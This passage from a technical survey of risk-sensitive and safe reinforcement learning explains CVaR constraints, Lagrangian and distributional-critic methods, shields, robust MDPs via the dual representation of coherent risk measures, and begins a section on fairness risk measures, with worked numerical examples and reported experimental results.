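$$\alpha\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z) = \int_0^\alpha \mathrm{VaR}_u(Z)\,du \;\le\; \int_0^1 \mathrm{VaR}_u(Z)\,du = E[Z] \le d.$$

Dividing by $\alpha$ gives $\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z) \le d/\alpha$. No tighter bound is possible, because policy B has a mean of 2 and a CVaR of exactly $2/0.2 = 10$. A designer could enforce a CVaR limit of $d$ by limiting the mean to $\alpha d$. In the example, this limits the mean to 1, which rules out policy A even though its cost never exceeds 2.

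A policy can meet a limit on expected cost and still exceed that limit in most episodes. *WCSAC* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2021) describes a two-step task in which each move earns a reward of 1 and incurs a cost of 1, with a limit of 1.95. A policy that moves with probability 0.9 at each step has an expected cost of 1.8, but in 81% of episodes it makes both moves and incurs a cost of 2.

### Risk in the objective or in a constraint

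Wang and Chapman write the general problem with one function of the cost in the objective and others, possibly of different costs, in the constraints. Putting the risk measure in the objective or in a constraint affects what an engineer learns from the result. Minimising CVaR returns the least risky policy available, whether or not it is acceptable. If B and C are the only options, minimising CVaR at $\alpha = 0.2$ selects C, with a CVaR of 6. Neither policy meets a CVaR limit of 5, so an engineer who sets that limit learns that the task, the equipment or the limit has to change.

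A constraint also keeps reward and harm in separate units, so someone only has to decide how much harm is tolerable. A single combined score would require them to decide before training how many deliveries are worth one collision. The drawback of a constraint is that a policy gets no credit for being safer than required. If the limit on CVaR is 5, a policy with a CVaR of 4.9 beats one with a CVaR of 1 even if its return is only slightly higher.

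### Training with a Lagrange multiplier

The usual way to train under a constraint is to charge the policy for breaking it and adjust the charge until the policy complies. The charge per unit of excess is the Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$. Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2018), in *Risk-constrained reinforcement learning with percentile risk criteria*, applied this to CVaR using policy gradient methods, which make the actions in high-scoring episodes more likely. With $R$ for the return, and with the threshold formula in place of CVaR, the problem becomes

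$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\;\max_{\pi,\,s}\;\; E[R_\pi] - \lambda\left( s + \frac{1}{\alpha}E\big[\max(Z_\pi - s,\,0)\big] - d \right).$$

After each batch of episodes, a simple version of the algorithm makes three updates:

- It raises the threshold $s$ if more than a share $\alpha$ of the episodes cost more than $s$, and lowers it if fewer did. This moves $s$ towards the VaR.
- It gives each episode the score $R - \frac{\lambda}{\alpha}\max(Z-s,0)$ and shifts the policy towards the actions that scored well.
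- It raises $\lambda$ if the estimated CVaR is above $d$, and otherwise lowers it, though never below zero.

Suppose the current policy is B, with $\alpha = 0.2$, $d = 5$ and $s = 0$. The CVaR is 5 above the limit, so $\lambda$ rises, and each accident lowers its episode's score by $100\lambda$. If the limit of 5 were on the mean instead, B would be 3 below it, so $\lambda$ would fall to zero and accidents would carry no penalty.

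If training settles, $\lambda$ is also informative, because it is roughly the extra return from permitting one more unit of cost. But training may not settle. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, point out that with neural networks the method doesn't guarantee that the final policy meets even a limit on the mean. In one of their runs with a simulated four-legged robot, a policy with an adjustable multiplier had a return of 2,715 partway through training and −628 at the end. Three runs with a fixed multiplier had an average return of 2,656.

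The policy may also need information about the cost it has already incurred. *Risk-Aware Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Non-Stationary Policies* (Yang, Jin and colleagues, 2024) compares policies that use only the current state with policies that also use the rank of the accumulated cost in its distribution. In a ten-step example with a cost limit of 15, both kinds earn 15.00 when the limit is on the mean. With a CVaR limit at $\alpha = 0.5$, the best returns are 12.07 without the extra information and 14.40 with it. At $\alpha = 0.1$, they are 9.40 and 13.93. Much of the return lost under the CVaR limits in this example was therefore due to the missing information about past cost. A policy that has this information can take more risk later in an episode if the cost so far has been low.

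### A critic that predicts the distribution of cost

Waiting for each episode to end before scoring it is slow, so many deep-learning methods train a second network, the critic, to predict what will follow from an action. Worst-case soft actor-critic (WCSAC), the algorithm that Yang, Simão and colleagues introduced in 2021, has one critic for reward and another for cost. The cost critic predicts a mean $Q$ and a variance $V$ for the future cost, and the algorithm treats that cost as normally distributed. CVaR then has a closed form:

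$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha = Q + \frac{\varphi(\Phi^{-1}(\alpha))}{\alpha}\sqrt{V},$$

where $\varphi$ and $\Phi$ are the density and cumulative distribution of the standard normal. The factor in front of the standard deviation is about 0.2 at $\alpha = 0.9$, 0.8 at $\alpha = 0.5$ and 1.75 at $\alpha = 0.1$. The policy maximises predicted reward minus a multiplier times this CVaR, and the multiplier rises when the CVaR exceeds the limit.

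Yang and colleagues trained a simulated robot to reach a goal while avoiding hazards in fixed positions. Each step inside a hazard cost 1, and the limit was 15. They tested each method's final policies in 300 runs, 100 for each of three training seeds:

| Method | Mean return | Mean cost | CVaR, α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 0.97 | 21.7 | 56.5 |
| Limit on expected cost | 0.27 | 14.3 | 141.8 |
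| WCSAC, α = 0.9 | 0.56 | 4.2 | 31.4 |
| WCSAC, α = 0.5 | 0.19 | 1.8 | 17.9 |
| WCSAC, α = 0.1 | −0.43 | 1.4 | 14.3 |

The expected-cost method met its limit but had a far worse tail than the method with no constraint. Its mean cost of 14.3 allows a CVaR of at most 143 at $\alpha = 0.1$, and its CVaR was close to that bound, so nearly all of its cost fell in the worst tenth of runs. WCSAC at $\alpha = 0.1$ brought the tail under the limit, and its return was 1.4 below the unconstrained method's, a small loss given that random actions score −20.1. Lower cost did not always come with lower return, since WCSAC at $\alpha = 0.9$ beat the expected-cost method on both, and three seeds are too few to say why.

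The normal approximation is a weak point because costs that include rare disasters aren't normally distributed. Policy B has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 6, so the formula gives a CVaR of 12.5 at $\alpha = 0.1$, but the true value is 20. *Safety-constrained reinforcement learning with a distributional safety critic* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2022), a later journal version of the work, uses a critic that learns quantiles instead. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) points out that WCSAC also sets its multiplier from the critic's predictions, so the penalty stays too low if the critic underestimates the tail early in training. The paper instead sets the multiplier from the costs of completed episodes.

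### When a tighter limit doesn't reduce the tail

These remedies don't always work. Tetteh and Fleming studied simulated robots in Safety-Gymnasium, a standard set of test tasks, with a limit of 25 on the cost of each episode. They ran each trained policy for 100 episodes and took the average of the ten highest episode costs as its CVaR. In three navigation tasks, policies trained with five standard expected-cost algorithms had CVaRs between 4.4 and 18.2 times the limit. Most of these policies also exceeded the limit on average, so the problem was visible without measuring the tail. The clearest case of a safe mean with an unsafe tail came from an object-pushing task, where the mean cost was 20 and the CVaR was 204, even though the algorithm penalised predicted tail cost during training.

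Tetteh and Fleming then tried four ways to tighten the constraint on navigation. One set the multiplier from recent tail costs, and another used a critic with 32 quantiles. As the penalties grew, the robots stopped doing the task and their return fell towards zero, but they did not become safe. CVaR stayed above about 130 and often rose.

Results were much better for locomotion, where the cost counts the steps a robot spends above a speed limit. An algorithm with a quantile critic kept CVaR within the limit on every seed for three of four robots. CVaR was useful for testing these policies, but they could meet the limit without being trained on it. When Tetteh and Fleming changed the algorithm to penalise the mean instead of the tail, it still met the CVaR limit on both robots they tried. Ordinary Lagrangian methods with a stricter target for the mean also met it, but only in single runs.

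Tetteh and Fleming suggest that the tail can be controlled when a policy can often produce episodes that are both safe and productive. This was true of the locomotion tasks, but in one button-pressing navigation task only 7% of episodes were both. The explanation is plausible, but the effect is hard to separate from that of task type, since every success was in locomotion and every failure in navigation. WCSAC succeeded on navigation in a world with fixed hazards, whereas Tetteh and Fleming drew a new layout for every episode, which may explain some of the difference.

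### Checking a trained controller

During training, a critic typically predicts the discounted future cost from a given state, but the requirement usually concerns the undiscounted total for the episode. An engineer therefore has to test the finished policy separately, and can use a more informative quantity for the test than the training cost.

Cleaveland, Lindemann and colleagues (2022), in *Risk Verification of Stochastic Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, assess risk using the margin by which a trajectory meets its specification. If the specification is that $c(x(t),t) \ge 0$ at every time $t$, the margin is the smallest value of $c$ along the trajectory. For a car in a corridor, it can be the closest the car comes to a wall. A negative margin means the car broke the specification. They run the controller many times, record the margin of each run, and compute an upper bound on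 the risk that holds with high confidence given the number of runs.

Suppose one controller keeps 1 metre from the wall in all ten runs, while another keeps 1.5 metres in nine runs and 0.1 metres in the tenth. Neither has crashed, so a chance constraint can't distinguish them, and the second has the better average margin. But in the worst fifth of runs, the second averages 0.8 metres and the first averages 1 metre. Cleaveland and colleagues use such comparisons to choose among neural-network controllers for a small racing car and an underwater vehicle that inspects pipelines. They also bound how much the risk can increase from a simulator to the real system, based on how far apart the two systems' trajectories are.

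Akella, Rosolia and Ames (2021), in *Learning Performance Bounds for Safety-Critical Systems*, note that the average margin can be positive for a system that almost always fails. For example, if nine runs miss the specification by 0.1 and the tenth meets it by 2, the average margin is +0.11. They subtract a multiple of the standard deviation from the average, which gives −0.52 in this example when the multiple is 1. But like the mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation for costs, this score isn't monotone, so it can improve when a run gets worse.

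### States that must never be entered

Some requirements allow no budget for violations. Lin, Moothedath and Borkar (2026) object in *Safety-Focused Reinforcement Learning Using Risk-Sensitive Coupled Control* that an expected cumulative cost spreads the danger of one moment over the whole trajectory, even though a car must keep its distance from other vehicles at all times.

The objection is right about any limit above zero. If the cost is 1 for an episode that enters the forbidden state and 0 otherwise, and the probability of entering is $p$, then the mean is $p$ and the CVaR is $p/\alpha$, up to a maximum of 1. Both are zero only when $p$ is zero, so a limit of zero on either one is an absolute prohibition, and the choice of risk measure makes no difference. The designer needs a way to enforce that limit, and a multiplier that reacts to violations can't provide one because violations must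 occur before it changes.

Lin and colleagues divide the work between a regular controller, designed for performance, and an emergency controller, meant to keep the system in the safe states. They score the emergency controller against the worst action the regular one could take, so safety doesn't depend on the regular controller choosing safe actions. The score is the long-run rate of decline in the probability that the system has never left the safe states. If this probability falls by 0.1% per step, only about 37% of runs are still safe after 1,000 steps.

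The mathematics is close to that of entropic risk. The probability of surviving $n$ steps is the product of the chances of staying safe at each step, and a product is the exponential of a sum of logarithms. Maximising the probability of survival therefore means maximising the expected exponential of that sum. This holds for unsafe states of any kind, but the method assumes that some emergency policy meets the safety requirement. That assumption fails if, for example, a car is already going too fast to stop.

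### Shields, and harm during training

A limit on the final policy's cost doesn't cover the damage done while the policy is still learning. One way to limit this damage is to add a shield, a separate mechanism that checks each proposed action and blocks or replaces any that are too dangerous.

Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *RECREG*, train a backup policy alongside the main one. The backup is trained only to minimise the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state. A shield accepts an action from the main policy only if taking it and then switching to the backup keeps the probability of reaching an unsafe state below a small threshold. The thresholds for all steps must add up to no more than the total permitted risk. If that total is 1% over 1,000 steps, the threshold for each step could be one in 100,000.

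The strength of the guarantee depends on what the designer knows in advance. Goodall and Belardinelli guarantee safety from the first training step only if the transition probabilities are already known and the backup policy is safe enough from every starting state. If the algorithm must estimate the probabilities from data, the guarantee is statistical. If it learns the danger of each action directly, without a model, the guarantee depends on the estimates converging and does not cover harm before they do.

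*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) handles unknown probabilities by first collecting samples, usually in a simulator, and computing a range for each probability. The shield then uses the worst values in those ranges. It also keeps a budget, the highest probability of a violation still allowed from the current state onwards. Suppose the budget is 0.05 and an action may lead to a state where the risk of a violation is 0.1. If the samples put the chance of reaching that state between 0.2 and 0.4, the worst-case risk is 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04, and the shield allows the action. With fewer samples, the range might be 0.2 to 0.6, and the shield would block the action because the worst-case risk would be 0.06.

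In tests on two versions each of a media-streaming task, a grid world and Pacman, these robust shields met the required safety probability. Shields built from single best estimates of the probabilities earned good rewards but often failed to meet it at small and moderate sample sizes. Staying safe with the robust shields meant lower rewards when data were scarce, and in one version of Pacman, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues couldn't build a shield from the smallest samples. With more samples, rewards came close to those of a shield that used the true probabilities.

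A shield that enforces a chance constraint bounds how often the system breaks a rule, both during and after training, but not how severe a violation is. A CVaR limit restricts the severity of the tail, but enforcing it with a multiplier does not guarantee that the policy meets the limit during training. For a harm with a clear boundary, such as entering a forbidden area, a shield is better if the designer can get a model or enough samples. For a harm that varies in degree, such as the volume of a flood, a designer might use a shield for the worst levels and a CVaR limit for the rest.

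### Harms missing from the data or the cost function

If a disaster happens once in 1,000 episodes, a test of 100 episodes will miss it about 90% of the time. The estimated CVaR will then not reflect the disaster, whatever the value of $\alpha$. The margins in Cleaveland and colleagues' method can help because near misses are more common than crashes, but only for failures with some warning signs.

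Shields have the same difficulty. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues note that no number of samples can prove that a dangerous transition is impossible. If a transition never occurs in 100 samples, the upper limit of a standard 95% confidence interval for its probability is still 3.6%. After 20,000 samples, the limit is about one in 5,400. They therefore assume either that the designer knows which transitions are possible, or that no possible transition is rarer than some minimum probability. The safety guarantee depends on that assumption.

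A harm that the cost function leaves out is worse, because more data won't reveal it. Its cost is zero in every episode, so its mean and CVaR are zero. A storm-drain controller that minimises the CVaR of overflow may release water too early for pollutants to settle, and no choice of $\alpha$ will correct this if the cost doesn't include water quality. A tight limit can make the problem worse if the policy meets it by moving harm to places the cost function doesn't cover. Shields have the same problem, since they enforce only the rules that someone wrote down.

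A cost function can also capture a harm only in part. In the locomotion tasks that Tetteh and Fleming used, every step above the speed limit costs 1, whether the robot is slightly too fast or going at twice the limit. A CVaR of zero means that even the worst tenth of test episodes had no speeding. But a CVaR of 20 could mean that those episodes averaged 20 steps slightly over the limit or 20 steps at a dangerous speed.

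## Robustness as a worst case over altered probabilities

CVaR depends on the probabilities used to compute it. If an engineer tests a car in a simulator where one day in ten is icy, but the real city has ice one day in four, the CVaR measured in the simulator will be wrong for the city. Coherent risk measures give some protection against this error because each one equals the expected cost under the worst of a set of altered probabilities, as mentioned earlier for CVaR. A designer who limits CVaR therefore also limits the expected cost under every alternative in the set.

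### The dual representation

Suppose there are $m$ possible outcomes with probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_m$. For every coherent measure $\rho$ there is a set $\mathcal{Q}$ of probability distributions over the same outcomes such that

$$\rho(Z) = \max_{q \in \mathcal{Q}} \sum_{i=1}^m q_i Z_i.$$

This is the dual representation, and $\mathcal{Q}$ is the risk envelope. We can imagine an adversary who sees the policy's costs and then picks the $q$ in $\mathcal{Q}$ that maximizes the expected cost. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) states the theorem for returns, where the adversary minimizes the expected return instead.

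The proof uses all four axioms. With $m$ outcomes, a cost is a list of $m$ numbers. Subadditivity and positive homogeneity make $\rho$ a convex function of that list, so at any cost $Z$ a flat surface touches the graph of $\rho$ from below. Positive homogeneity also makes the surface pass through the origin, so it is the graph of a weighted sum $\sum_i q_i Z'_i$. This sum equals $\rho(Z)$ when $Z' = Z$ and is at most $\rho(Z')$ for every other cost $Z'$.

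The other two axioms make the weights probabilities. If some $q_i$ were negative, a cost of −1 in case $i$ and 0 elsewhere would have a weighted sum above zero, but monotonicity requires its risk to be at most zero. A cost of $c$ in every case has risk $c$, whether $c$ is positive or negative, so the weights must add up to 1. The set $\mathcal{Q}$ contains the weights for every $Z$. Conversely, any maximum of expected values satisfies all four axioms.

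For CVaR, the adversary may multiply each probability by at most $1/\alpha$:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z) = \max\Big\{\sum_i q_i Z_i \;:\; 0 \le q_i \le \frac{p_i}{\alpha},\ \sum_i q_i = 1\Big\}.$$

Policy B costs 20 in one case out of ten and nothing in the rest. At $\alpha = 0.2$ the largest multiplier is 5, so the adversary raises the probability of the bad case from 0.1 to 0.5 and spreads the other 0.5 over the zero-cost cases. The expected cost rises from 2 to 10, which is the CVaR. Policy C costs 6 in five cases. The adversary can put all the probability on those five, but the expected cost is then only 6. *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (2025) calls $1/\alpha$ a perturbation budget. At $\alpha = 1$ the budget allows no change, so the CVaR equals the mean.

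EVaR has a different envelope. It limits the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another:

$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_i q_i \ln\frac{q_i}{p_i} \le -\ln\alpha.$$

This is the average logarithm of the multipliers, weighted by the altered probabilities. *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) gives both formulas for finitely many outcomes. If no multiplier exceeds $1/\alpha$, their average logarithm can't exceed $\ln(1/\alpha)$. EVaR's adversary can therefore choose any altered probabilities that CVaR's can, so EVaR is never below CVaR.

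EVaR's adversary can raise the probability of rare events much more than CVaR's can. At $\alpha = 0.2$, CVaR's adversary can raise the probability of a one-in-a-thousand accident to 0.005, while EVaR's can raise it to about 0.32. CVaR at this level therefore offers little protection if a rare failure turns out to be common, but EVaR may make the policy far more cautious than the evidence supports.

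A designer can also choose the set of altered probabilities (the envelope) first and then check which risk measure it gives. *On the Dual Representation of Coherent Risk Measures* (2015) does this for the mean, the worst case, CVaR and several other measures. A designer who trusts the forecast of how many days will be icy, but not the accident rates on icy and dry days, can choose a set that fixes the number of icy days and lets the accident rates vary.

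### Charging the adversary instead of limiting it

Convex measures such as entropic risk don't have to be positively homogeneous, so the touching surface no longer has to pass through the origin. The gap becomes a penalty $D(q)$, which the adversary pays for altering the probabilities:

$$\rho(Z) = \max_q \Big\{ \sum_i q_i Z_i - D(q) \Big\}.$$

A coherent measure is the special case where the penalty is zero inside $\mathcal{Q}$ and infinite outside it. For entropic risk, the penalty is $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)/\beta$ (Zhang, Hu and Li, 2023, *Soft Robust MDPs and Risk-Sensitive MDPs*). With policy B and $\beta = 0.1$, the adversary does best by raising the probability of the bad case to 0.45. The expected cost is then 9.0 and the penalty is 4.1, so the entropic risk is 4.9, as calculated earlier.

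| Measure | What restrains the adversary | Probability of B's bad case | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | no changes allowed | 0.1 | 2 |
| Entropic risk, β = 0.1 | a charge of KL/β | 0.45 | 4.9 |
| CVaR, α = 0.2 | no multiplier above 5 | 0.5 | 10 |
| EVaR, α = 0.2 | KL of at most ln 5 | 0.86 | 17.3 |
| Worst case | only that impossible cases stay impossible | 1 | 20 |

VaR is not in the table because every maximum of this form is convex and VaR isn't. Mean plus variance is convex but not monotone, so its weights can be negative. For the earlier cost of 0 or −10 with equal chance, the weights are 5.5 and −4.5, which can't be probabilities.

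### A budget spread over an episode

In a sequential problem, the outcomes are whole trajectories. Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, let the adversary multiply the transition probability at each step $t$ by a factor $\delta_t$, as long as the product along every trajectory stays within the budget:

$$\delta_1\,\delta_2 \cdots \delta_T \le \frac{1}{\alpha}.$$

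The highest expected cost the adversary can cause provably equals the CVaR of the policy's total cost. A trajectory's probability is the product of its transition probabilities, so multiplying each transition probability by a factor multiplies the trajectory's probability by the product of those factors. The constraint on that product is the same as the constraint on multipliers in CVaR's envelope.

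Suppose a robot's main brake fails with probability 0.1, its backup then fails with probability 0.1, and a crash, which happens only if both fail, costs 20. The chance of a crash is 0.01 and the expected cost is 0.2. At $\alpha = 0.2$, the adversary can raise either failure probability to 0.5, but not both. Chow and colleagues describe this limit as "the worst cannot happen at each time." Either change raises the chance of a crash to 0.05 and the expected cost to 1, which is the CVaR.

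They describe the altered process as a Markov chain, where the next transition depends only on the current state, but Grand-Clément shows that the altered probabilities must in general depend on the whole history. Suppose a car has an accident with probability 0.1 on each of two days, each accident costs 20, and the car returns to the same depot in between. Its CVaR at $\alpha = 0.2$ is 20. The adversary reaches this expected cost by raising the chance of an accident to 0.5 on the first day. On the second day, it leaves the chance at 0.1 if the car has already had an accident, because that used up the budget, and raises it to 0.9 otherwise. An adversary that ignores the first day's outcome can raise the expected cost only to 12.

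The equality applies to a fixed policy. Chow and colleagues also proposed an algorithm for finding the best policy. Hau and colleagues later showed that this algorithm can fail, but the equality doesn't depend on it.

Chow and colleagues tested the idea on a grid of 3,312 cells with 80 obstacles. A simulated vehicle received a penalty of 1 per move and 40 for a collision, and 5% of its moves went in a random direction. They computed a risk-neutral policy, which minimised the mean penalty, and a second policy that minimised CVaR at $\alpha = 0.11$. Then they made 20 new maps, in which each obstacle had moved to a neighbouring cell with probability 0.5, and ran each policy 20 times on each map. The risk-neutral policy failed in more than 120 of the 400 runs and the CVaR policy in 5. The CVaR policy took a longer route, but its average penalty on successful runs was only slightly higher, at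 18.9 instead of 18.1. The difference in failures is large, though it comes from a single task, and the runs on one map share the same obstacles.

### Robust and soft robust MDPs

A separate line of research assumes the model may be wrong. A robust MDP replaces the single list of transition probabilities with an uncertainty set of candidates, and the goal is to find the policy with the best worst-case expected return over that set. Achab and Neu (2021) give two reasons for this approach in *Robustness and risk management via distributional dynamic programming*. The designer may have estimated the probabilities from noisy data, or an outside party may be able to influence them.

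The shape of the set, as well as its size, affects what kind of policy is best and how hard the problem is to solve. In an (s,a)-rectangular set, the adversary chooses the probabilities for each state and action separately, and at least one best policy is deterministic and depends only on the current state. In an s-rectangular set, the adversary's choices for different actions in the same state can be linked, and the best policy may have to randomise. *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) notes that the problem is strongly NP-hard without some structure of this kind.

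The CVaR of the total cost corresponds to a set that isn't rectangular, because all the steps share one budget. A designer can get a rectangular set by applying CVaR afresh at every step to the remaining cost, which gives a nested risk measure. Grand-Clément shows that the adversary may then choose, at every step, any next-state probabilities that are at most $1/\alpha$ times the original ones, so in effect the budget resets at every step. With the two brakes, the adversary can raise both failure probabilities to 0.5, so the chance of a crash is 0.25 and the expected cost is 5 instead of 1.

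Zhang and colleagues study soft robust MDPs, which charge the adversary for changes. For costs, the value $V(s)$ of a state, meaning the lowest worst-case cost from there on, satisfies

$$V(s) = \min_a \Big\{ c(s,a) + \gamma \max_{\hat p}\Big( E_{s' \sim \hat p}[V(s')] - D(\hat p, p_{s,a}) \Big)\Big\},$$

where $p_{s,a}$ is the original distribution of the next state, $\hat p$ is the adversary's replacement, and $\gamma$ is a factor below 1 that discounts later costs. The inner maximum has the form of the dual representation, so it is a convex risk measure of $V(s')$. Zhang and colleagues prove that a soft robust MDP and an MDP with nested convex risk have the same values, both for any fixed policy and for the best one, provided that the penalty and the measure match.

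With a penalty, the designer no longer has to set a boundary between plausible and implausible models, and computation gets easier. If the penalty is KL divergence, the inner maximum is the entropic risk, which can be computed from an average of exponentials without searching over $\hat p$. The designer still has to choose the size of the penalty, which is no easier to interpret than $\beta$.

Earlier definitions of nested risk applied the risk measure to the policy's random choice of action as well as to the next state, so the corresponding uncertainty set changed with the policy. Zhang and colleagues apply the measure only to the next state, separately for each action, and then average over actions. Their penalty is therefore the same for every policy, as one would expect if it describes the environment. The two definitions agree for deterministic policies.

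### Luck and ignorance

The dual representation treats bad luck and a wrong model alike, but only bad luck evens out over time, as the farm example showed. Suppose drone D has a known 0.1 chance of crashing each day, and each crash costs 20. Drone E has a 0.1 chance of having a design flaw that makes it crash every day; otherwise it never crashes. On any single day, both drones have policy B's distribution of costs and a CVaR of 10 at $\alpha = 0.2$. Over 100 days, D will cost about 200, while E will cost either 0 or 2,000.

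Applying the risk measure only to the models, as in the earlier robustness requirement, separates D from E, which then score 2 and 10 a day. Petrik calls this approach soft-robust, but Zhang and colleagues use that term for something else. A designer can instead be cautious about luck and models together. *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) applies CVaR to the total return when the agent also has a prior over models, so a single adversary reweights both. Over 100 days, that measure would also penalise E far more than D.

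Petrik points out that an unknown model doesn't change over time. A pest's response to a pesticide, for example, is the same in May and June even if nobody knows what it is. An adversary that represents this ignorance should therefore choose one model and keep it. An adversary that chooses again at every step better represents disturbances that do vary, such as gusts of wind.

### Risk over transition models without a minimax game

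Training against a worst-case model usually means solving a minimax problem: the policy improves, an opponent searches for the model that hurts it most, and the two repeat this throughout training. Queeney and Benosman (2023), in *Risk-Averse Model Uncertainty for Distributionally Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning*, avoid the search. They assume a distribution $\mu$ over transition models and apply a spectral risk measure $\rho$ to the models at every step. The predicted future cost of action $a$ in state $s$ is

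$$Q(s,a) = c(s,a) + \gamma\,\rho_{p \sim \mu}\Big( E_{s' \sim p}\big[Q(s',a')\big]\Big).$$

Here $\rho$ applies across the models, not to the randomness within each one. A matching formula for predicted reward gives more weight to low values. The policy maximises predicted reward subject to a limit on predicted cost.

By the dual representation, this is the same as letting an adversary reweight $\mu$ at every state and action. The method is therefore distributionally robust, meaning it guards against the worst distribution over models in a set. The adversary needs no training, because the worst reweighting for a spectral measure is known in advance. It gives the largest weight to the model with the highest predicted cost, with weights decreasing as predicted cost falls. The algorithm samples five models, sorts their predicted costs and takes a weighted average. With the Wang transform, which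 Queeney and Benosman used, the weights are about 0.46, 0.23, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.06. If the five predictions are 8, 4, 3, 3 and 2, the plain average is 4 and the weighted average is about 5.5.

The algorithm also needs only one training environment. It takes a transition the robot made and stretches or shrinks the movement in each coordinate by a random percentage, 10% on average. Each perturbed transition represents a slightly different model. The method can therefore be used on a real machine, where an adversary that interferes during training could cause damage.

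Queeney and Benosman tested it on five simulated control tasks: one with a cart and pole, two with a walking robot and two with a four-legged robot. Each episode had 1,000 steps, each unsafe step had a cost of 1, and the limit on expected cost was 100. They trained five policies per task and tested them in environments with altered physical parameters. One of the alternatives they compared was domain randomization, which trains on many versions of a simulator and optimises the average. One version varied the same parameter as the tests, and another varied a different one. Reward and cost in the table are relative to standard safe reinforcement learning.

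| Method | Met the cost limit | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard safe RL | 51% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Perturbed models, risk-averse | 80% | 1.08 | 0.51 |
| Perturbed models, plain average | 74% | 1.05 | 0.67 |
| Domain randomization, right parameter | 76% | 1.14 | 0.72 |
| Domain randomization, wrong parameter | 55% | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| Trained adversary | 82% | 1.05 | 0.48 |

Averaging over the perturbed models raised the share of safe results by 23 percentage points, and the risk measure added 6 more. Its effect varied by task. It raised the share from 60% to 76% in one walking task, but made almost no difference in one of the four-legged tasks and slightly lowered the share in the other walking task. Using the trained adversary instead was about as safe overall, and it met the limit every time with the four-legged robot. The risk measure's main advantage is therefore that it gives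 similar protection without interfering in training.

These tests limited expected cost, so a policy that counts as safe here could still have a few terrible episodes. The method guards against errors in the model, but it averages cost over the chance outcomes within each model.

### Errors outside the set

An adversary that multiplies probabilities can't raise a probability of zero. If a simulator has no ice, every trajectory with a skid on ice has probability zero, and it stays at zero for CVaR and EVaR at any $\alpha$. Even the worst case covers only trajectories that are possible under the model. Strictly, Chow and colleagues' guarantee didn't cover their own grid test, because moving an obstacle made collisions possible in cells where the original map allowed none. The CVaR policy still did well because it had kept its distance from the obstacles.

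Some uncertainty sets do allow new outcomes. Petrik describes sets that contain all transition probabilities within a small distance of the estimate. If the distance is the sum of absolute differences and the limit is 0.1, the adversary can move up to 0.05 of the probability to any state, including one the model never reaches. The designer then has to know what would happen in that state, which data from the original model can't show. Queeney and Benosman's perturbations can also produce states that training never visited, but reweighting can't include any model to which $\mu$ gives no probability. Domain randomization had a similar problem when it varied the wrong parameter, and it was barely safer than no randomization.

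Another difficulty is that $\alpha$ sets the size of the budget but not the kind of error it covers. Suppose a robot slips with probability 0.01 at each of 100 steps in the model, and with probability 0.02 on the real floor, which is a small and ordinary modelling error. A trajectory with five slips is about 12 times as likely on the real floor, well over the budget of 5 at $\alpha = 0.2$. CVaR's set therefore excludes the real floor, even though it includes bizarre alternatives in which the probability of slipping depends on the number of earlier slips. EVaR's set does contain the real floor, because the total divergence over the episode is about 0.39 and the limit is 1.61. Over 1,000 steps, however, the divergence is 3.9, and EVaR's set excludes the real floor too.

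A policy may still do well on a floor outside the set, but the theorem does not guarantee it. A designer who knows which errors are likely should put them into the uncertainty set directly, for example as a range of slip probabilities, instead of hoping that some value of $\alpha$ covers them.

### Too much caution

Renewing the budget at every step has the opposite problem. With two brakes, the adversary could make a crash 25 times as likely. With ten safeguards in a row, each with a failure probability of 0.1, the factor would be $5^{10}$, or almost ten million. Chow and colleagues call this kind of set "very conservative". Petrik reports that, in a comparison of methods for optimising EVaR, policies trained with nested CVaR scored worse than risk-neutral policies on all five test problems. On one problem, nested CVaR scored 132 and the risk-neutral policy scored 186, where higher is better.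 Queeney and Benosman's adversary also chooses separately for each state and action, but their perturbations were small, and the policies earned more reward than the standard ones in the altered environments.

One compromise is to let the adversary depart from the original model only a fixed number of times per episode. Grand-Clément shows that the best policy then depends on the current state and the number of departures so far. Using this policy therefore requires counting departures, which may not be observable. For example, a robot can observe that it slipped, but not whether it slipped because the floor was more slippery than the model assumed or because it was unlucky.

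Needless caution can also arise with a single budget. *Planning for Risk-Aversion and Expected Value in MDPs* (2021) gives an example at $\alpha = 0.1$ in which the adversary raises the probability of a bad transition from 0.1 to 1, so the good transition gets a probability of zero. In reality, the good transition still happens nine times out of ten, and when it does, Chow and colleagues' algorithm minimises the worst possible cost from there on, as if the adversary had an unlimited budget. The 2021 paper shows that CVaR doesn't require this. After the good transition, its method instead optimises the expected value while keeping the CVaR unchanged.

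## Fairness as risk spread over people

When a risk measure expresses fairness, $Z$ is the average loss of a person picked at random from everyone the policy affects, as in the earlier example with ten people.

Williamson and Menon (2019), in *Fairness risk measures*, worked this out for classifiers, which are models that sort cases into categories, such as loan applicants into good and bad risks. They pick a group at random instead of a person. For a sensitive feature $S$ such as gender or race, $L_s$ is the average loss of the people with $S = s$. They call a classifier perfectly fair if $L_s$ is the same for every group, and approximately fair if the losses deviate little from one another. The quantity to minimise is

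$$R(L_S) = E[L_S] + D(L_S),$$

where $D$ is a measure of deviation. The first term keeps losses low and the second keeps them close together.

### Seven axioms for groups

Williamson and Menon call $R$ a fairness risk measure if it satisfies seven axioms. Most are familiar from coherent measures, but they mean something different when the cases are groups:

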